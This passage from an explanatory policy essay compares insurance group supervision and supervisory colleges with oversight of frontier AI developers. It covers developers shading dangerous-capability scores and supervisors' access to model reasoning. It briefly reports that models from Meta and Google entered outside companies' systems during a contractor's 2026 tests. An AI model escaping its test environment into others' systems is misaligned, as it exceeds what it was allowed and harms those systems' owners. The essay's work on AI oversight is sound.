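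Firms may also start to write their reports for the supervisor. American insurers already complain about this, and the ECB's frequent requests for better documentation would encourage it. In its July 2026 letter, the ACLI warned that standardising how insurers present their risks could hide what is specific to each company.

Supervisors' discretion also has dangers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's full paper, acknowledges that supervisors have real power and sometimes limited accountability, though it argues that they often use that power effectively. The Federal Reserve's qualitative objection was powerful partly because a bank couldn't be sure in advance what would satisfy the Fed. A supervisor could reduce these problems by giving written reasons, allowing appeals and challenging a firm's conclusion only when it can point to contrary evidence, not merely because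 the conclusion is unusual.

### What challenge would take in AI

The EU has the strongest powers over frontier AI developers, but the Commission has been able to fine them only since 2 August 2026. Two months is too short to judge how willingly it and the AI Office will use their powers, and the RBS case shows that a supervisor can have a power and barely use it.

In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to accept embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, as ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. These evaluators could review material, ask questions and request more information, as far as the company allows. They couldn't order the company to do anything, and it could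 presumably end the arrangement. They would be much more useful if they also had to report serious disagreements to a public authority.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A scale like this would make pledges easier to compare, because calling evaluators "embedded" doesn't specify what they can see.

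What they can see matters more. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, suggests that supervisors should have access to any evidence the company's own safety team relies on or should rely on. This could include:

- logs of what the models produce, with customers' identities removed;
- the written reasoning that a model generates before it answers;
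- versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what it is able to do;
- in some cases, the model's internal workings or its training data.

The supervisor would normally start with the company's risk management process and investigate further when something looked wrong, for example by trying to repeat a surprising test. Repeating tests is especially valuable because a developer can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything. If Heron, the hypothetical developer, gives its model one hour and no tools for a hacking test, the model may fail a task it could complete in a day with the right software.

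A supervisor could borrow the design of the American loan study by having Heron and an outside team test the same model separately. If Heron's scores were consistently lower than the outside team's for dangerous abilities but not for harmless ones, the supervisor would have good reason to suspect that Heron was shading its scores.

Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff dedicated to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to the same essay. There are three to six American companies at the AI frontier by the essay's count, so teams of 20 would require 60 to 120 people. Bank supervisors usually charge firms for the cost of supervision, and New York's AI law already allows this. Wills thinks governments can recruit some experts by offering them public service and real decisions to make, even if they can't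 match the salaries.

But staff who spend years with one company may come to share its views, or hope to work there. National loyalty can have the same effect. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, studied an EU exercise in 2011 that required banks to strengthen their capital. Banks substantially improved their reported capital through regulatory adjustments, without a matching increase in equity or a reduction in risk. The extent of these adjustments varied between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks. A government that regards its AI developers as national champions would be under similar pressure. Rotating staff would help, as would reviews by outside supervisors like those the American states carry out on each other.

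### A remedy to replace the capital add-on

A capital add-on is useful because the supervisor can vary its size, impose it without proving that anyone broke the law, and remove it when the firm fixes the problem. It also protects depositors and policyholders directly. Extra capital could help an AI developer pay compensation, but it wouldn't stop a model from breaking into a hospital's network.

The ECB's restrictions on banks' models are a closer parallel. If a supervisor thought Heron's hacking test was too weak, it could order a new test and, until Heron had done it, bar the model from using the internet inside the company. It could also limit how many copies run at once, require human approval for certain actions or delay a release. Wills proposes a similar range of measures, from spreading good practice among developers to delaying deployments, requiring modifications and, in extreme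 cases, revoking a licence. The licence gives the supervisor its authority, because the law would ban any company that didn't submit to supervision from certain activities, such as very large training runs.

Restrictions would create the same incentive to shade reports as capital requirements do. Suppose an honest report would delay one of Heron's releases and cost it $100m, and the supervisor would detect a misleading report half the time. The penalty would have to exceed $200m to make honesty cheaper. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1m. The EU's maximum for Heron, with $3bn of revenue, would be $90m, too little even if detection were certain. The supervisor would also need the power to impose a much longer delay on a developer that hid a problem than on one that reported it.

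The supervisor also needs to act quickly. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital may accept the risk of a later penalty in exchange for relief now. Similarly, a developer racing a competitor to release a model may decide that getting there first is worth a fine two years later. The supervisor should therefore be able to impose a temporary restriction within days, with a prompt right of appeal, and deal with fines afterwards.

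## Groups, lead supervisors and supervisory colleges

A supervisor can restrict only the companies it has power over, but losses at another company in the same group can ruin a firm. American International Group (AIG) is the standard example. Its financial products unit, which wasn't an insurer, had promised to cover other firms' losses on securities backed by American mortgages. Meanwhile, AIG's life insurers had lent out bonds they owned, taken cash as collateral and invested much of it in mortgage securities. In 2008, after the mortgage market fell, the unit's customers demanded cash, and the firms that had borrowed the bonds returned them and wanted their money back. That September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85bn.

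State insurance commissioners supervised AIG's insurers and could see the bond lending, but they had no authority over the financial products unit. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that mostly dealt with savings banks, was responsible for the group as a whole because AIG owned a savings bank. Even an honest self-assessment by each insurer would have missed the unit's bets, because they weren't on any insurer's books.

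### The American response

American regulators mainly responded by also examining insurers' owners and sister companies. One result was the ORSA, which an insurer can complete for its whole group, in which case it must send the report to the lead state. Most of the other powers come from the NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act* (2021), another model law for states to enact. Whoever ultimately controls an insurer must file a yearly enterprise risk report with the lead state, naming the risks anywhere in the group that could seriously harm the insurer, such as those AIG's financial products unit once posed.

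The act presumes that anyone with 10% of a company's votes controls it, though the owner can rebut this. An insurer must also give the commissioner 30 days' notice of large dealings inside its group, and the commissioner can block them during that time. If the river-valley insurer were American, with the same figures in dollars, it would have to give notice before lending a sister company $12m, which is 3% of its $400m of assets.

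An insurance group can use a captive, an insurer that companies own to cover their own risks, to take risk off its main insurer's books. Suppose the river-valley insurer buys its extra flood cover from a captive with the same parent. The captive has £10m of capital, and the common formula, which ignores location, requires only £5m. The insurer's own flood loss falls from £150m to £60m, but the captive now owes the other £90m.

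| £ million | Insurer | Captive | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital held | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Required by the common formula | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Needed on the firm's own assessment | 100 | 90 | 170 |

The group needs £170m, less than the £190m its two companies need separately, because a great flood and heavy losses elsewhere probably won't coincide. The figure combines the full £150m flood loss with £80m for everything else by the square-root rule. The insurer passes on both measures, but the group is £60m short on its own assessment. A reader who saw only the insurer's report would think the reinsurance had solved the problem, so it matters that the NAIC now tells groups in its manual to include their captives.

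### The Group Capital Calculation

The NAIC added the Group Capital Calculation to the model act in December 2020. It adds up the capital requirements of the companies in a group, with adjustments, much like the method in the middle row of the table. Several kinds of group are exempt, including a group whose only insurer operates in one state, and a foreign group whose home supervisor accepts the American approach to group supervision. The lead state can still require the calculation for a foreign group's American operations.

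In the table, the group holds £110m against a requirement of £85m, so it looks healthy under the calculation. The formula leaves out the valley, so the group total does too. The calculation can still identify a company that holds little capital against a known requirement, and it gives commissioners comparable figures across groups. Some regulators and insurers had confused the calculation with the capital section of the ORSA, and in June 2026 the NAIC decided to post a presentation explaining the difference.

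A separate proposal that year would have linked the ORSA to the Group Capital Calculation. The IAIS had adopted a worldwide capital standard for large international groups in December 2024, and the United States is implementing it through its own method, which also adds up each company's requirements. According to *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (Hamilton, 2026), the IAIS had accepted that method as a basis for comparable results but flagged two issues, interest rate risk and the timing of supervisors' intervention. An NAIC working group's draft review then proposed that the ORSA manual describe the Group Capital Calculation as an appropriate measure of regulatory capital at the head of an international group.

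In its July letter, the ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, asked the NAIC to allow, but not require, groups to use the calculation to report group capital. That seems right, because if every group reported the regulators' sum as its own view of its capital, the captive in the example would disappear from the ORSA as well. But the regulators' figure is a useful check, and a group whose own estimate is much lower should have to explain why.

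### Which groups count as international

ComFrame, the IAIS's extra standards for international groups, applies to groups that pass two tests. The NAIC's *Internationally Active Insurance Group* sets them out:

- The group sells insurance in at least three jurisdictions, and at least 10% of its premiums come from outside its home jurisdiction.
- On a three-year average, it has at least $50bn of assets or $10bn of premiums.

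These three invented groups show how the tests work, taking every figure as a three-year average.

| Group | Premiums | Assets | Jurisdictions | Premiums from abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British group | $20bn | $45bn | 3 | 6% | Not international |
| Linden, Swiss | $8bn | $60bn | 5 | 40% | International |
| Maple, American | $12bn | $30bn | 2 | 25% | Not international |

In the American model act, the 10% test counts premiums written outside the United States instead of outside the group's home country. If the British group earns 3.5% of its premiums in America, 96.5% come from elsewhere, so it passes the American test but fails the global one. This probably matters little in practice, because an American commissioner would normally accept the PRA as the group's main supervisor, but it shows that two laws that copy the same standard can cover different groups.

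Supervisors have some discretion to include or exclude a group. For example, they can exclude one that qualifies only because exchange rates moved. They should review each decision at least every three years.

The IAIS's *Register of IAIGs* (2026) listed 61 groups in October 2026, under supervisors from 19 jurisdictions. Nine American states supervise 13 of them. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, supervises AIG. A group's supervisor isn't always the one closest to its head office. Delaware supervises Fairfax, which is based in Toronto.

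### How a college works

A supervisory college is a standing body of the supervisors responsible for different parts of one multinational group. The members first agree on a group-wide supervisor, which leads the work and usually chairs the college. They start by considering the home supervisor of the company at the head of the group. If there are several candidates, they look at where the group makes its main decisions and takes on its main risks, and which authority has the staff and legal powers for the job.

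The group-wide supervisor then proposes the college's members. A subsidiary's supervisor may deserve a seat because the subsidiary is a large part of the group, or because it is a large part of its local market despite being a small part of the group. Some colleges have an inner and an outer tier, or meet by region. The members sign a coordination agreement on information, meetings and crises. Under the American model act, the insurer pays the commissioner's reasonable costs of taking part, including travel.

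Members should tell the group-wide supervisor about events such as a new business model, a change of directors, a large loss, or a transfer of risk to an unregulated company. The last is aimed at captives and units like AIG's. The group-wide supervisor sends back an analysis of the whole group. For international groups, the IAIS requires supervisors to meet at least once a year and to keep exchanging information between meetings. The agenda covers governance, risk management, the main risks, dealings within the group and capital. According to the IAIS's *Operationalising amendments to ComFrame* (2024), the college also discusses a summary of the group's results under the new worldwide capital standard.

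But a supervisory college has no power to compel anyone. The IAIS describes the coordination agreement as not legally binding, and cooperation does not give members the power to make joint decisions. The group-wide supervisor should seek consensus, and each supervisor remains responsible for its own decisions. Under the American act, a commissioner likewise gives up no authority to a college. Even a commissioner who leads the supervision of a group can compel changes abroad only through the foreign regulators' own powers.

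Suppose the British group's American insurer has $400m of capital and earned $60m last year. After a flood in Asia, the parent wants a $100m dividend from it. The PRA, which chairs the college, thinks the money would be more useful at the parent. Under the NAIC's dividend limit, the American commissioner can block anything above the lower of 10% of the insurer's capital and its earnings last year, which here is $40m. The commissioner would probably do so to protect American policyholders. The PRA can argue for the dividend in the college but can't overrule the commissioner.

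This protects each country's policyholders, since a foreign supervisor can't sacrifice them to save the rest of the group. But if every supervisor traps money in its own country at the same moment, a group with enough capital in total can fail because it can't move any of it. A college can reduce that risk, though not remove it, by agreeing in advance on what each member would do.

### Do colleges work?

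The IAIS has assessed in two rounds how its members apply its standards on systemic risk. The first round covered ten jurisdictions, including the United States and Britain, and the IAIS's *Summary of outcomes of the 2025 progress monitoring* (2026) followed up on all ten. Asia Insurance Review (2026) reported that the second round covered Australia, Bermuda, Italy, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, which supervise ten international groups. Together, the 16 jurisdictions supervise 58 of the 61 groups now on the register.

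In the second round, the IAIS (2026) found robust processes for identifying international groups, but some gaps in analysing group-wide risk and in using what supervisors had learned about the wider market when they took action. Supervision of AIG went wrong in the analysis of the group, which takes more judgement than the mostly arithmetical task of identifying one.

These reviews check whether supervisors follow the standards, so they can't show whether a college has ever caught a problem that its members would have missed alone. Outsiders can't tell either, because colleges meet in confidence. The IAIS expects each college to assess its own effectiveness regularly, but colleges have no general duty to publish the result.

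AIG is a bad precedent for supervisory colleges. The Office of Thrift Supervision told Congress in 2009 that it had been holding yearly colleges on AIG since 2006, with foreign supervisors and American state regulators taking part, so the supervisors were already meeting when the group ran into trouble. Colleges have clearer rules now, but they still need a member who understands the group's riskiest business and has the power to stop it.

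### One model, four companies

AI developers can also spread their work over several companies, some of which may be outside the group. Suppose Heron, the invented developer, splits into two companies. Heron Research trains the models and Heron Services sells access to them. Kestrel, a cloud company, hosts the models, and Plover, a contractor, tests them for dangerous abilities.

Splitting into separate companies doesn't take Heron below the revenue threshold in the American state laws, because those laws count affiliates' revenue. But they put their main duties on the company that trained the model. In the EU, the main duties fall on the provider, which could be Heron Services, because a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

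| Risk | Company closest to it | Assessment that covers it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can break into networks | Heron Research | Its framework and internal-risk summaries; the EU model report | Depends on what Heron tests for |
| A customer uses the model for an attack | Heron Services | The EU model report; in America, Heron Research's framework | The American duty falls on a company that doesn't deal with customers |
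| A thief copies the model's weights from the servers | Kestrel | Heron Research's framework, which must cover security | Heron may know little about Kestrel's defences |
| The model gets out during a test | Plover | Heron Research's framework, if it covers how outside testers work | Plover has no duty to assess itself |

The last row is based on events in 2026, when models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, a contractor that neither developer owned. A definition of the group based on ownership would have left out Irregular.

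Insurance law would leave Irregular out as well. In the American model act, control doesn't include power that comes from an ordinary commercial contract for services, so neither Plover nor Kestrel would be part of Heron's group. The act would presume that Kestrel controlled Heron if it held 12% of Heron's votes, but not if it held the same stake in non-voting shares, although its servers would be equally vulnerable to theft in either case. The IAIS lets a group-wide supervisor seek information from some companies that the head of the group doesn't control, but probably not from an independent contractor.

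The NAIC's model act has the better tool. It lets a commissioner order an insurer to hand over information held by someone else, if the insurer can obtain it by contract or otherwise. An insurer that can't get the information has to explain why in detail and say who has it. If the commissioner finds the explanation without merit, the insurer can face a daily fine or lose its licence.

An AI law could use the same rule. Heron chose to give its model to Plover, so Heron's assessment should cover what could go wrong there, and its contract should entitle it to Plover's logs. The supervisor could then get the logs through Heron without needing any power over Plover. Heron would have to cover Kestrel's security in the same way. A large cloud company might refuse to open its systems to every customer's regulator, in which case an independent security report could be a reasonable substitute.

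If Meta and Google used the same contractor, each would see what happened in its own tests but wouldn't necessarily learn that the contractor had a similar problem with the other's model. Contracts wouldn't solve this. A supervisor that received both reports would notice the connection, but if one developer reported to California and the other to the EU, the two authorities would have to talk to each other to find it.

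### A college for AI

No existing arrangement clearly does this. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel and a dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026), but neither government has announced that it will share information about individual companies. The international network of AI institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, has run joint tests of models and compared methods. Most of its members can't compel a developer to hand over information, so they have little supervisory information to exchange.

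The likely members of a college are the EU's AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new oversight office, the Illinois emergency management agency and Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute tests models by agreement with developers, over whom it has no power. It should still be a member, because it could tell the others whether a developer's test results were believable.

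Choosing a lead supervisor would be awkward. Most American developers have their head offices in California, but the state's emergency office has no general power to make rules for developers or inspect them. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but American authorities might not accept a European chair for American companies. New York is a sensible compromise, because its oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises AIG and MetLife as groups and knows how colleges work. The AI Office could lead on anything that required withdrawing a model from the European market.

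The members would also need legal permission to share information. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement. California's law lists who may receive developers' reports, and foreign regulators aren't on the list, so the legislature would probably have to add them. New York could ask for the power to share before its law takes effect in January 2027.

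Meeting once a year would be too infrequent for the pace of AI releases. The college would need a rule requiring any member that learns of a model getting into an outside system to tell the others within a day or two. Insurance supervisors already have to inform each other as soon as they become aware of a crisis.

The college still couldn't order Heron to do anything. If the members agreed that Plover's test environment was unsafe, the Commission could use its own powers over Heron's models in Europe, but no American member could order Heron to stop the tests. In an insurance college, most members can at least act in their own jurisdictions. Until the states give their agencies similar powers, an AI college would mostly help its members learn about problems sooner.
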